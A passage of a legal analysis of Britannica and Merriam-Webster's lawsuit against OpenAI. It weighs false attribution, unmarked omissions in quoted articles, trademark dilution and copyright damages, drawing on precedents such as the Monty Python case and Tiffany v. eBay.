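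If ChatGPT instead paraphrases Britannica's account of the quarrel correctly and links to the article, the publishers' trademark claim should fail. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the New York appeals court held that eBay could use Tiffany's name to describe genuine Tiffany jewellery, because the description was accurate and did not imply that Tiffany endorsed eBay. An accurate citation is similar. Trademark law does not let the publishers stop others from naming them truthfully, even if they may lose a visit to their site. They might still have a copyright claim if the paraphrase followed their wording too closely.

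A third answer gives the year of the duel as 1805 and lists six sources at the end, with Britannica fourth. Britannica's article gives the correct year, 1804. The answer does not state that all six sources support the date, though a reader might assume so, and the list can include pages ChatGPT did not rely on. The publishers would probably struggle to show that many users connect the mistake with Britannica specifically. Their case would be stronger if ChatGPT placed a Britannica citation directly after "1805". Readers would then have good reason to think the year came from Britannica, unless they opened the link and found the error.

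In the last case, the user asks, "Where does Britannica say the duel took place?" ChatGPT guesses without searching the web, and replies that according to Britannica the men met in Hoboken, New Jersey. They met in nearby Weehawken. Perplexity has argued that repeating a publisher's name is especially innocent when the user's prompt already contains it, and OpenAI could say the same. But the answer is false whether or not the user named Britannica. In a similar dispute before Judge Preska, the Times and the Tribune have argued that Perplexity cannot blame users for what its system produces.

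This guess resembles the facts of *Cohere* more closely than the other three answers. There, too, the user asked for a named publisher's text, and the model allegedly made it up without retrieving anything. Here the user wanted Britannica's account and was told that this was it. If ChatGPT had guessed Weehawken, and Britannica's article says the same, the credit would be accurate and the publishers would have no complaint, even though ChatGPT never opened the article. OpenAI could also avoid the problem by having ChatGPT open the article first or say that it has not checked what Britannica says.

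## Britannica text with parts left out

The publishers' second trademark theory can apply to an answer even if Britannica wrote every sentence in it. According to Reed Smith's summary, paragraph 69 of the complaint alleges that ChatGPT omits or changes parts of the publishers' text while purporting to reproduce it, and that it implies the text is complete and accurate by not disclosing the changes.

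Suppose a Britannica article says that Hamilton's and Burr's seconds disagreed about who fired first in the duel, and then gives each second's account. If ChatGPT reproduced the article under Britannica's name but left out the disagreement and the account by Burr's second, readers would see only the claim by Hamilton's second that Burr fired first. They would wrongly believe that Britannica says so too, even though Britannica wrote every word they read.

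If ChatGPT invents a quotation, the publishers can show that the words appear nowhere in their work. If it leaves out part of their text without saying so, the remaining words are still theirs and correctly credited, so they have to prove that the answer gave a false impression of the whole. Paragraph 69 also covers changed wording, which is closer to invention because Britannica did not write the altered sentence.

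### The "Druid" and "Physics" articles

Press accounts of the OpenAI complaint mention the omission theory but don't describe any ChatGPT answer with a missing passage. The publishers gave two detailed examples of omission in their earlier suit against Perplexity, which used the same legal framework, according to The Next Web. Those examples are allegations about Perplexity's system, so the publishers will need others from ChatGPT.

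Both appear in the complaint in *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. and Merriam-Webster, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2025). In the first, a user asked for "Britannica content only" and received a slightly reworded copy of the article "Druid". The user then asked for "the exact passages from the Britannica article". Perplexity allegedly reproduced large parts of the article word for word but left out some paragraphs.

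In the second, a user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics, and Perplexity condensed a broader article, "Physics". When the user asked for the exact passages, it allegedly copied the sections "Quantum mechanics" and "Fundamental forces and fields". It left out two sections that come between them in the original, "Relativistic mechanics" and "Conservation laws and symmetry", without telling the user.

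Perplexity may have left these paragraphs out because its model never received them. The publishers say the omission happened "mysteriously", but their complaint quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explaining that the system should "pick relevant paragraphs from each document" and write its answer from them. A model that receives only selected paragraphs may have no indication in its input that others exist. ChatGPT also gives its model excerpts of the pages it fetches, so it could make the same mistake.

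Neither example is as clear as the publishers suggest. "The exact passages from this article" could mean every passage or only the relevant ones, and a librarian asked about quantum physics might also skip the section on relativity. The publishers allege that Perplexity presented its copies as "exact reproductions" of the articles, but a passage can be exact without being the whole article. Their better argument is that the text ran from one section to a later one with nothing to mark the omission.

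### Monty Python's cut programmes

The closest precedent is a 1976 decision by the federal appeals court in New York about the British comedy group Monty Python. The group wrote its television scripts for the BBC under an agreement that let the BBC make only minor changes without consulting the group, and none after recording. The BBC then licensed the programmes to Time-Life Films, which supplied them to the American network ABC. Time-Life's contract allowed cuts for commercials and censorship, although the BBC apparently had no right to permit them.

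On 3 October 1975 ABC broadcast three half-hour programmes as a 90-minute special, with 24 minutes removed. Some cuts made room for commercials, and others removed material that ABC considered offensive, including the words "hell" and "damn".

Monty Python sued on 15 December to stop a second special, due to air eleven days later. The trial judge agreed that the editing had damaged the group's work, but thought cancelling the special at such short notice would hurt ABC too much. He ordered ABC to tell viewers that the group dissociated itself from the programme. An appeals panel suspended that order and let ABC say only that it had edited the programme.

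After hearing the case in full, the appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction against further broadcasts. Lumbard (1976), writing for the court in *Terry Gilliam et al. v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc*, gave two grounds. The first was that ABC had probably infringed the group's copyright in the scripts, because it had cut about 27% of the material and the contract restricted editing.

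The second ground, the Lanham Act, is the one that helps Britannica. The court held that a description of a product can violate the Act if it is "technically true" but creates a false impression of the product's origin. After watching both versions of the second special, the judges found that the cuts sometimes removed the climax of a sketch. In one sketch, a father recites words with sexual overtones until the mother empties a bucket of water over him. ABC removed that sequence, so the father was dry at one moment and soaked the next. Monty Python had written everything that was left, but the court called the result a "mere caricature of their talents".

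Judge Murray Gurfein agreed with the result but doubted that the Lanham Act required an injunction. He wrote that the credit was correct because the programme was Monty Python's work "so far as it goes". In his view, the Act deals with misdescription and does not protect artistic integrity, so a notice that the group had not approved the editing would remove any violation.

The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression left by a television broadcast, since viewers had no original to compare it with and anyone who tuned in late would miss a notice at the start. Those objections to Gurfein's solution are much weaker for ChatGPT, which can put a notice directly above the text and link to the original article.

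The decision was also provisional. The court found that Monty Python was likely to win, but said a full trial might produce different findings.

### How courts have read the decision since

In a commentary on the case, the law firm Finnegan says that courts after 1976 appeared to have accepted a version of "moral rights" under the Lanham Act. Moral rights, well established in Europe, include an author's right to have a work presented as the author created it. But courts did not treat every bad edit as a violation. In *Choe v. Fordham* (1995), a Manhattan judge rejected a law student's claim over an article that a journal had printed with numerous errors, because the errors distorted it far less than ABC had distorted the sketches.

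The Monty Python decision applied a single statutory provision, which Congress split into two clauses in 1988. Finnegan explains that the first covers confusion about the source of a work, and the second covers misrepresentation of the work through commercial activity.

The division is a serious problem for the omission theory. Someone who mistakes half of the "Physics" article for all of it is wrong about whether it is complete, but not about who wrote it. Completeness is a characteristic of the text, so it seems to fall under the second clause. But a private answer to one user probably falls outside that clause because it is not advertising.

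*Dastar*, the 2003 Supreme Court decision about uncredited television footage, adds to the difficulty. The Court suggested that a seller who advertised a copied video as quite different from the original series might be liable under the second clause, not the first. It also pointed out that Congress had acted expressly when it wanted to give authors moral rights. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 protects certain paintings, sculptures and other works of visual art, but not the text of an encyclopedia.

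*Dastar* did not overrule the Monty Python decision, and the publishers can reasonably respond to *Dastar* that readers are mistaken about approval as well as completeness, because they assume Britannica issued the article in the form they see. ABC's viewers made much the same mistake. This argument works best for a badly mangled article and hardly at all for one that is merely shorter, since readers are unlikely to care whether Britannica approved a sensible cut.

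### When a cut misleads

A quotation usually leaves out most of its source, and courts have generally held that the Lanham Act does not require companies to volunteer information. An omission can support a claim only if it makes something else in the answer misleading. The publishers therefore need to point to something in the answer that would lead readers to think they had the whole text.

The clearest case is an express false statement, for example if ChatGPT introduces seven paragraphs of a ten-paragraph article with "Here is the full Britannica article". Even without such a statement, a user who asks for "the exact article" and gets several continuous paragraphs under Britannica's name will probably assume that nothing is missing.

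In *Hillman Periodicals v. FTC* (1949), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an FTC order requiring a publisher of abridged novels to disclose the abridgment clearly. The case arose under a different statute, but someone who buys a novel expects all of it, much as a user who asks for an article by name expects the whole article.

A cut that changes the meaning can also mislead someone who knows that the text is incomplete. Merriam-Webster's entry for "literally" gives the traditional sense and then a second one, in which the word means "virtually" and exaggerates for emphasis. If ChatGPT left out the couple of lines on the second sense and showed only the first as Merriam-Webster's definition, a reader might conclude that Merriam-Webster rejects the second. Many people look the word up to find out whether that sense is accepted.

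The amount removed is, on its own, a poor guide to whether an omission misleads. An answer that quotes two sentences from a 3,000-word article omits more than 98% of it and normally misleads nobody. In the Monty Python case, the 27% cut mattered because viewers expected complete programmes. The court acknowledged that a licensee may make small adjustments.

The table applies this to a ten-paragraph Britannica article on the duel. It assumes that ChatGPT copies the wording exactly and names Britannica. No court has ruled on these situations, so the assessments are estimates.

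| What ChatGPT shows | Omission claim | Copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, labelled as an excerpt | Very weak, unless the cut reverses the meaning | Fairly weak, because the copy is short |
| The same paragraph without a label | Weak, unless the user had reason to expect more or the cut changes the meaning | Fairly weak |
| Seven paragraphs run together, after a request for "the exact article" | Strongest | Strong |
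| The same seven, with a note that three are missing | Weak | Strong |
| All ten | None | Strongest |

Labeling the single paragraph makes little difference, since few people would mistake one paragraph for an encyclopedia article. A label could matter more for a dictionary, where a complete entry may be that short. Labeling the seven paragraphs matters far more because it would probably defeat the omission claim, though it would not address the copying.

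ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes would not serve as that label. A user might check the seven paragraphs, find every statement true, and still not realise that three others are missing.

### Fuller copying as the cure

OpenAI could point out that the publishers object both when ChatGPT copies too much of an article and when it copies too little. Restoring the three missing paragraphs would end the omission but strengthen the publishers' copyright claim. Cutting the article further would help OpenAI on copyright but might distort it more.

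The two claims are compatible, though. The publishers can object to the seven paragraphs as copying and to the unmarked gap as misleading, and Monty Python made both kinds of claim about the same broadcast. The tension does affect how OpenAI can fix the problem. A user who asks for a whole article may get only part of it because of the word limit that OpenAI describes in the news cases. If ChatGPT does not explain this, a safeguard against copying could produce the omissions that the publishers complain about.

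OpenAI can avoid both claims without reproducing the whole article. ChatGPT could decline the request and link to Britannica's page, or quote a sentence or two and say that the article continues there. It could also give the facts in its own words and label the result a summary.

The publishers would probably reply that OpenAI could also have bought a licence or linked users to their websites. This is an inference, since reports of the OpenAI complaint do not describe their answer to this objection, but it fits their arguments against Perplexity. In that case, Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster cited Perplexity's licences with other publishers as proof that a market exists, and quoted the Copyright Office's contrast between abridged versions of articles and hyperlinks.

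A link would help OpenAI defend itself against the omission claim, but it might bring Britannica almost no readers. In the same complaint, the publishers say that the links in Perplexity's answers bring them a "de minimis" number of visits, although the service has about 22 million active users. They also argue that citations discourage visits, because an answer with sources already looks reliable. The publishers would presumably also want ChatGPT to show less of the article, so that people had a reason to open it.

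A licence would settle the copying dispute, but it would cover omissions only if its terms addressed them. ABC had a licence from the BBC, and the dispute arose because Monty Python had never given the BBC a right to edit that it could pass on. Gurfein thought that the Lanham Act does not apply if a contract permits a licensee to distort a work. If Britannica licensed its articles to OpenAI, it would therefore need terms on how far ChatGPT may shorten them and what OpenAI must tell readers about the cuts.

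## Harm to a famous name without confusion

Dilution, the other claim in count five, does not depend on anyone being confused. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1125(c), the owner of a famous mark can stop a use that is likely to weaken the mark's distinctiveness or damage its reputation. The owner does not have to show that the two companies compete or that it has lost money.

Judge Stein has twice set out the same four elements in cases against OpenAI:

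- The mark is famous.
- The defendant uses it in commerce.
- The defendant began using it after it became famous.
- The use is likely to dilute the mark by blurring or tarnishment.

### Blurring and tarnishment

Blurring happens when people stop associating a famous name with a single source. The standard examples are Kodak pianos and Buick aspirin. A buyer might know that the camera company doesn't make pianos, but if enough unrelated firms used the name, "Kodak" would no longer bring only cameras and film to mind.

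Tarnishment is harm to a famous name's reputation. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Ohio ruled against a Kentucky shop called Victor's Little Secret, which sold lingerie and sex toys, because its name was likely to tarnish Victoria's Secret.

The publishers don't have to prove that dilution has already happened. In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled for the shop because the statute then required actual dilution. Congress responded in 2006 by rewriting the statute so that likely dilution is enough. It also made fame harder to establish by limiting protection to marks that the general public across the United States widely recognises, so a name known mainly to librarians would not qualify.

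### Judge Stein's two rulings on fame

Congress listed four factors that judges may weigh in deciding whether a mark is famous: the length and reach of its advertising and publicity, the volume and geographic spread of sales under it, how widely people actually recognise it, and whether it is on the main federal register or an older one.

Judge Stein first applied them in the suit by the Daily News newspapers. Four of the papers, the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Mercury News and The Denver Post, claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had tarnished their names by putting them on "lower-quality and inaccurate writing". Their examples included a chatbot answer that The Denver Post had published research suggesting smoking could cure asthma. (*Journalistic Implications of AI*, a commentary on the claims, lists The New York Times in this group in place of the New York Daily News. The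 Times had pleaded a separate dilution claim, which OpenAI did not ask the judge to dismiss at that stage.)

OpenAI argued only that the four papers had not plausibly alleged fame. Judge Stein disagreed in an April opinion (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). He pointed to allegations that each paper had circulated for more than 100 years, and that together they had readers in all 50 states and had won 30 Pulitzer Prizes. Several of the marks were registered, and the papers said they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on their operations. He found only that the papers had alleged enough to continue, not that most Americans had heard of, for example, The Mercury News of San Jose, California.

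The second ruling was stricter. Ziff Davis claimed that seven of its marks were famous: MASHABLE, LIFEHACKER, CNET, ZDNET, PCMAG, BABYCENTER and IGN. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, let the federal dilution claim continue only for MASHABLE.

Audience size does not explain this result. Mashable averaged 12.9 million unique visitors a month and had 22.7 million social media followers. The other six publications ranged from 3.2 million to 23.9 million monthly visitors and from 1.1 million to 53.5 million followers, so at least one of them failed despite having nearly twice as many visitors as Mashable.

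The wording of the complaint mattered. Ziff Davis alleged that Mashable had built its readership and won its awards "under the MASHABLE Mark", but described the other publications' success without connecting it to their marks. It also gave no advertising figures for individual marks and reported revenue only for broad categories such as technology and shopping.

The distinction is narrow, since anybody who knows the website CNET presumably knows it by that name. A plaintiff can also easily add the missing connection in a sentence or two. The ruling is best read as a warning about drafting complaints, and it is weak evidence that the six marks are obscure.

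Both rulings addressed only fame, the one element of dilution OpenAI had challenged. Sookman read the Ziff Davis decision as allowing dilution claims over AI output that contains none of the mark owner's content, but Judge Stein did not decide whether such output blurs or tarnishes a mark.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the newspapers' dilution claims were among those Judge Stein cut or kept out in August 2026. The effect on Britannica depends on why he did so. If the newspapers had given up dilution, as they gave up their claims over users' infringement, Britannica could still argue every point.

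### Which of the publishers' marks are famous

Britannica sued OpenAI three months after the Ziff Davis ruling, so its lawyers had a chance to write the complaint with that ruling in mind. The passage that Piracy Monitor quotes refers to the publishers' "famous trademarks", but a judge would want facts showing that the marks are famous. Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster's *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity shows the kind of facts the publishers can offer.

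The publishers allege that Britannica has been in business for more than 250 years. They say that britannica.com had over one billion sessions in 2024 and that other Britannica websites, including merriam-webster.com, had another 1.4 billion. They also say that 150 million students in more than 150 countries use Britannica's services.

These numbers measure different things from Mashable's, though they sound much larger. A session is a visit, so a person who looks up one word every day accounts for 365 sessions a year, while a count of unique visitors includes that person once a month. The student figure is worldwide, but only recognition in the United States counts. The publishers would do better to give the number of American visitors, which they presumably have.

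The Perplexity complaint also has some of the weakness that defeated the claims for six of Ziff Davis's marks. The publishers describe the success of their businesses at length, then assert in a single paragraph that all their marks are famous. But they also call Britannica "a household name", which is at least an allegation about the name itself. The table compares four marks on the facts in that complaint. The last column is an estimate, since no court has ruled on any of the four in these cases.

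| Mark | Facts the publishers allege | Main difficulty | Prospect of proving fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Britannica" | More than 250 years in business; six listed registrations of the name, the oldest from 1984; over one billion sessions in 2024 | The figures do not separate American users | Good |
| "Merriam-Webster" | Founded in 1831; tens of millions of visitors every month; over 800,000 Instagram followers | The company has not used this name throughout its history | Good |
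| "Merriam-Webster's Collegiate" | The Collegiate Dictionary is "among the best-selling books in American history" | No number of copies; people may remember only "Merriam-Webster" | Uncertain |
| Britannica's thistle logo | A registration from August 2024 | Nothing about whether the public recognises it | Poor |

"Britannica" on a website should fare best, because the word serves the same purpose in the web address, the company's name and a ChatGPT answer. If MASHABLE, the name of a publication founded in 2005, can meet the fame requirement at the pleading stage, a name as old as Britannica should too, provided the publishers tie their history to it. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the publishers should also easily show that the name was famous first.

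Merriam-Webster's business dates to 1831, but the company was called G. & C. Merriam for much of its history and became Merriam-Webster, Incorporated in 1982. Under Judge Stein's distinction between brands and marks, a judge could give less weight to the earlier years. This probably makes little difference to the result, because the name has been on dictionaries for decades and millions of people use the website.

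"Merriam-Webster's Collegiate" is part of the book's title, so sales of the book are sales under the mark, an advantage lacking in the marks on which Ziff Davis lost. The publishers would still have to supply a sales figure and show that the public recognises the full phrase. A person who sees it in a ChatGPT answer may notice only "Merriam-Webster's".

The thistle is the hardest mark to prove famous. Many people who know the word "Britannica" could not say whose thistle it was, and ChatGPT would normally show it, if at all, as a small icon beside the name. In 2008 a federal court in Texas held that even the University of Texas's longhorn logo was not famous enough for a dilution claim. College football fans knew the logo from national broadcasts, but the university had not shown that the wider public did.

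In their case against Perplexity, the publishers also allege that all of their listed marks are "incontestable", a status that rules out some challenges to a mark's validity. The status requires five years of continuous use after registration, so three of the listed registrations, which date from 2023 or 2024, are too recent to qualify. A mark can also be incontestable without being famous.

Fame is harder to prove than to plead. The handbag maker Coach lost a dilution claim against an educational publisher in 2012 despite showing large sales and heavy advertising. One of its surveys found that women aged 13 to 24 knew the brand well, but the survey did not include older women or any men. Britannica would face the same objection if it surveyed only teachers and students. Some claims over well-known names fail before survey evidence is considered. Law360's *Judge* (2026) reported that a federal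 judge in New York dismissed a dilution claim by the United States Polo Association on 4 March 2026 for failure to establish fame.

The publishers could have reduced this risk by adding a claim under New York's dilution statute, which protects strong marks without requiring nationwide fame. Such a claim might be the best way to protect the thistle mark. The Daily News papers brought one, and Judge Stein let it continue in April 2025, rejecting Microsoft's argument that the statute unconstitutionally regulates business outside the state.

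### Whether a citation can blur a name

Fame is probably the easiest part of the dilution claim for Britannica to prove. It is harder to explain how OpenAI could blur the name "Britannica" by using it to refer to Britannica itself.

Congress defined blurring as an association, arising from the similarity between a mark and a famous mark, that impairs the famous mark's distinctiveness. It gave judges six factors to consider:

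- How similar the two marks are.
- How distinctive the famous mark is.
- How far its owner is the only one using it.
- How widely people recognise it.
- Whether the defendant meant to create an association with it.
- Whether people actually make that association.

These factors are designed for cases involving a second mark, such as a piano maker's "Kodak", and are a poor guide when there is only one. Several favour the publishers almost automatically, because the names are identical, OpenAI wants users to think of Britannica when ChatGPT cites it, and users do think of it. The same would be true of a school essay with Britannica in its footnotes. If anything, a correct citation strengthens the link between Britannica and its name.

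*Tiffany v. eBay* is a serious obstacle to Britannica's dilution claim. Many of the "Tiffany" items that people sold on eBay were counterfeit, and Tiffany argued that this diluted its name. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because eBay had never used the name for a product of its own, so there was no second mark or product to dilute Tiffany's.

The publishers' best answer is that invented text is a second product. In Tiffany v. eBay, counterfeiters made the fake jewellery and eBay only provided a place to sell it, but OpenAI's own model produces the fake when ChatGPT makes up an article and attributes it to Britannica. If this happened often, "Britannica" would come to refer to a language model's text as well as the text by Britannica's editors, and the name would be less useful to somebody looking for the editors' work.

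That argument makes sense for whole invented articles, but it applies poorly to a wrong date after "according to Britannica". It also depends on scale, because a few dozen invented paragraphs that each reached one user would do little harm to Britannica's name, just as a single Kodak piano would do little harm to Kodak's.

The publishers put the theory a little differently in the Perplexity case, alleging that users associate Perplexity's answers with them and that this association impairs the distinctiveness of their marks. In *Starbucks v. Wolfe's Borough Coffee* (2013), the New York appeals court held that an association is not enough without likely harm to the famous name's distinctiveness. It ruled for the small roaster that sold "Charbucks" coffee, even though about 30% of the people in a survey said the name made them think of Starbucks.

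### False text as tarnishment

Tarnishment fits the facts better than blurring because the publishers' complaint, that ChatGPT puts errors under names people associate with accuracy, is about reputation. According to Reed Smith, the publishers plead blurring "and/or" tarnishment against OpenAI, whereas the Daily News papers relied on tarnishment alone.

Courts have usually found tarnishment where a defendant linked a famous name to shoddy goods or to something sexual, obscene or illegal. An invented encyclopedia article fits the first category quite well, because an encyclopedia is supposed to be accurate, so a false article is defective.

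A 2002 decision about the New York Stock Exchange gives the publishers some support. A Las Vegas casino had called part of its gambling floor the "New York $lot Exchange". The New York appeals court held that the exchange could take its state-law tarnishment claim to trial, because the joke might suggest that the exchange, like a casino, was rigged against its customers. The possible harm was to the exchange's reputation for integrity, even though casinos are legal and slot machines are not shoddy. Britannica's reputation for accuracy is similar. The case differs in that the casino used a play on the exchange's name, while ChatGPT uses Britannica's actual name to refer to Britannica.

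The kind of error would matter to a tarnishment claim. If ChatGPT told a user that, according to Britannica, Burr and Hamilton fought in 1805, the public would hardly think less of Britannica. If ChatGPT told a parent that Britannica recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the answer could seriously harm Britannica's name. The newspapers' smoking example is of this second kind. The publishers' reported examples about the duel are harmless mistakes, and a few of those would make a weak claim.

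OpenAI could add that a reputation for accuracy can survive some errors. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 science articles in Britannica and Wikipedia, and reported an average of about three inaccuracies per article for Britannica and four for Wikipedia. Britannica strongly disputed the study. If OpenAI raised it at trial, the publishers would have to argue that ChatGPT's fabrications are worse than the ordinary mistakes readers already forgive.

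The plaintiffs would also need a survey showing that users think less of Britannica after reading false answers. Showing that users dislike the answers would not be enough. In an earlier round of the Starbucks case, the company showed that many people who connected "Charbucks" with Starbucks had a bad impression of the name "Charbucks". The appeals court thought this was the wrong question, because it did not show that those people thought less of Starbucks. The BBC's survey finding about lost trust is only indirect evidence that users would think less of Britannica.

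The omission theory is even weaker as a dilution claim. A reader might find a shortened article thin, but one such article is unlikely to damage Britannica's name unless the omission makes Britannica appear to say something false or offensive.

### Uses that Congress excluded

A use that blurs or tarnishes a famous mark is still lawful if it is fair use, news reporting or commentary, or noncommercial use. An answer about an 1804 duel is not news, so OpenAI would probably rely on the exclusions for fair use and noncommercial use.

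The fair use exclusion expressly includes nominative use, so OpenAI has a stronger defense here than against the confusion claim, where the federal appeals court in New York treats nominative use as only part of the test. If ChatGPT quotes Britannica correctly and links to the article, the exclusion should end the dilution claim, even if Britannica loses a visit because of the answer.

But the exclusion applies only to a use "other than as a designation of source for the person's own goods or services". OpenAI would say that ChatGPT never presents itself as Britannica. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, VIP lost the exclusion's protection because it had used a parody of the whiskey's name as the brand of its own dog toy, whereas "Britannica" in a ChatGPT answer identifies another company.

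The publishers could reply that the invented text is OpenAI's own product and that ChatGPT has named Britannica as its source, which, read literally, is a designation of source for OpenAI's own goods. They could add that a false attribution is not a "fair" use. The publishers' reading seems better for an invented article several paragraphs long. OpenAI has the better argument for a single made-up sentence inside an answer that is plainly ChatGPT's, because the name describes where one claim supposedly came from and does not brand the answer.

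The exclusion for noncommercial use may help OpenAI more. In *Mattel v. MCA Records* (2002), the maker of Barbie dolls sued over the pop song "Barbie Girl". The federal appeals court in California held that the song was noncommercial under the dilution statute, even though the record company sold it, because it did more than advertise. A ChatGPT answer explaining why Burr challenged Hamilton also does more than advertise. If Judge Stein followed that reasoning, the statute would not cover most of what ChatGPT writes, including false text and answers to paying subscribers.

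The publishers can reply that the California decision does not bind a New York court, and that in *Jack Daniel's* the Supreme Court refused to treat the dog toy as noncommercial merely because it was a parody. The second argument again requires them to show that OpenAI used the name to mark its own product. OpenAI did not need to raise the exclusion in the two motions that Judge Stein decided, because it was contesting fame. It would have more reason to raise it against Britannica, because the age of that name makes its fame harder to contest.

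## The money the publishers ask for

The publishers have not named a sum, and The Washington Times called the damages sought from OpenAI "unspecified". This is normal, because a federal plaintiff need not name a sum at this stage. According to Ticong, the complaint ends by asking for statutory and actual damages, restitution of profits, attorneys' fees, costs and a permanent injunction (a court order to stop the conduct). Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster asked for the same things from Perplexity, plus "any other relief that may be permitted by law or equity".

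The publishers cannot collect everything on that list. Under copyright law, they must choose between statutory damages and actual losses, and trademark law allows statutory damages only for counterfeiting and cybersquatting. Copyright damages could range from a few hundred thousand dollars to several billion, depending largely on how many "works" Britannica owns and when it registered them.

### Statutory damages for copyright

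Statutory damages are sums a court can award without proof of loss. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), they range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, but can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The publishers can choose statutory damages instead of their actual damages and OpenAI's profits at any time before final judgment.

The range applies to each work, not each copy, because one award covers all of a defendant's infringements of the same work. This is true even if every instance of copying for an answer is "a separate violation", as the publishers say in the Perplexity complaint. The range would be the same whether ChatGPT repeated the article on the Hamilton–Burr duel to one user or to a million, although a jury might choose a higher figure within it for a million.

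Counts three and four, which concern infringement by users, probably would not multiply the award either. In 2011 record companies argued that the file-sharing service LimeWire owed them a separate award for every user who had shared a song. Judge Kimba Wood of the Manhattan federal court rejected the argument, noting that the damages could run into the trillions.

The total can still be enormous when many works are involved. A jury awarded $1 billion against Cox, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, though the award was later overturned on appeal.

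### Whether an encyclopedia is one work

Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the Copyright Act's definition of a compilation includes "collective works", such as an encyclopedia. If each of Britannica's nearly 100,000 articles instead counted as a separate work, the minimum statutory damages would be about $75 million and the maximum for wilful infringement about $15 billion.

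The federal appeals court in New York applied the rule strictly in *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010). Two songwriters had released two albums, and the defendants sold digital copies of the albums and of individual tracks. The court allowed one award for each album, not one for each song, for a total of $2,400. It declined to follow other appeals courts that ask whether each part has economic value of its own.

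Britannica's best answer is that it publishes its articles one at a time. In *Bryant* the court stressed that the songwriters had chosen to issue albums. In *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016) the same court upheld separate awards for songs that the record companies had also sold individually. Each Britannica article has its own web address, so a reader can open "Druid" by itself.

The publishers have made that argument harder, though. In the Perplexity complaint, they describe the articles as parts of "at least 12 'collective works'". They list 14 registrations: the 12 collective works, the print volumes of the *New Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the eleventh edition of *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary*. A judge could reasonably hold them to that description. A website that readers use as an encyclopedia also looks much more like the statute's example than a song sold on its own does.

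Fourteen is only a guess for the OpenAI suit, but a reasonable one, because that suit concerns about the same number of articles as the one against Perplexity, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World described the two as similar. A few extra registrations would not change the total much, since each could add at most $150,000.

### The registration dates

Section 412 of the Copyright Act may reduce the count further. It rules out statutory damages and attorneys' fees if the infringement began before the owner registered the work. An owner who registers within three months of first publication can still claim both.

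The Perplexity complaint lists the registration numbers but not the dates, which the publishers leave to the attached certificates. The numbers for the 12 collective works begin with "TXu", the Copyright Office's prefix for unpublished text, and all fall within a run of 71 consecutive numbers. The Office therefore probably handled them together, and the numbers are high enough to suggest that it did so in 2025.

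If that estimate is right, Britannica registered its online articles too late. According to The Decoder, the publishers allege that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, memorised much of their content. ChatGPT's web search was also available before 2025.

The publishers could argue that OpenAI starts a new infringement whenever it trains a new model. Courts have generally been unsympathetic to such arguments. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), a clothing company kept using a copied hang-tag after the owner had registered the design. The federal appeals court in California refused statutory damages because the later copying continued what the company had been doing before registration. Training a newer model on the same articles looks similar. The publishers would have a stronger claim for articles they wrote later and registered promptly, because OpenAI could not have copied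 those articles before they were written.

OpenAI may also object that Britannica registered articles as unpublished even though anyone can open them online. The registrations would probably survive this objection, because courts disagree about whether putting a text on a website publishes it, and under *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) an honest mistake about the law does not invalidate a registration. But if the works are unpublished, the three-month grace period does not apply to them.

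The two print registrations are in a much better position because their numbers belong to a series the Copyright Office was using in the mid-2000s, about a decade before OpenAI existed. The publishers would still have to show that the text OpenAI copied from their websites also appeared in those books. That should be fairly easy for a dictionary definition, which can go unchanged for decades, and harder for an encyclopedia article that editors have since rewritten.

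The table shows the results of each way of counting, assuming that the publishers prove infringement of every work in the row.

| Works counted | Number | Minimum | Maximum, not wilful | Maximum, wilful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every online article | Nearly 100,000 | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| Every registration in the Perplexity complaint | 14 | $10,500 | $420,000 | $2.1 million |
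| The two print registrations | 2 | $1,500 | $60,000 | $300,000 |

The last row seems the most likely if Britannica did register the online articles in 2025. Even if the publishers persuaded Judge Stein to count each article separately, § 412 would still exclude those that OpenAI copied before registration.

Wilfulness matters less to statutory damages if the count is that low, because proving it for two works would raise the maximum by only $240,000. In New York, wilfulness means the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. OpenAI can point to the government's support for its fair use argument as evidence that it reasonably thought training was lawful. OpenAI has less support for retrieval, and the publishers will say it was on notice from November 2024, when they approached it about licensing.

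Attorneys' fees could easily exceed any of the figures in the last row. A court may order the losing side in a copyright case to pay the winner's fees, whether the winner is the plaintiff or the defendant. Section 412 would prevent the publishers from recovering fees for works they registered late, but the court could still order them to pay OpenAI's.

### A licence fee as the measure of loss

Section 412 does not limit actual damages, so the publishers may prefer to prove their loss. Under § 504(b), they can recover that loss plus any of OpenAI's profits from the infringement not already counted in it.

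One measure of loss is the price of the licence the defendant should have bought. In *Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a designer sued over an advertisement in which a model wore his unusual eyewear. The New York appeals court let him seek a reasonable licence fee, based partly on evidence that a magazine had paid him $50 for a photograph of the eyewear. The court looked to the market price rather than the $2.5 million he had asked for. Britannica would therefore need evidence beyond its own asking price in the 2024 talks.

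Other companies' deals give some evidence of a market price. In the Perplexity complaint, the publishers cite Reddit's agreement with Google and The New York Times's with Amazon, without giving the sums. Press reports put the Reddit deal at about $60 million a year and the Times deal at $20 million to $25 million a year. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

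Dotdash Meredith, which owns the financial reference site Investopedia, may be a closer comparison. Adweek calculated from the parent company's accounts that OpenAI was paying Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year. Three years at that rate would be $48 million, 160 times the highest figure in the table's last row.

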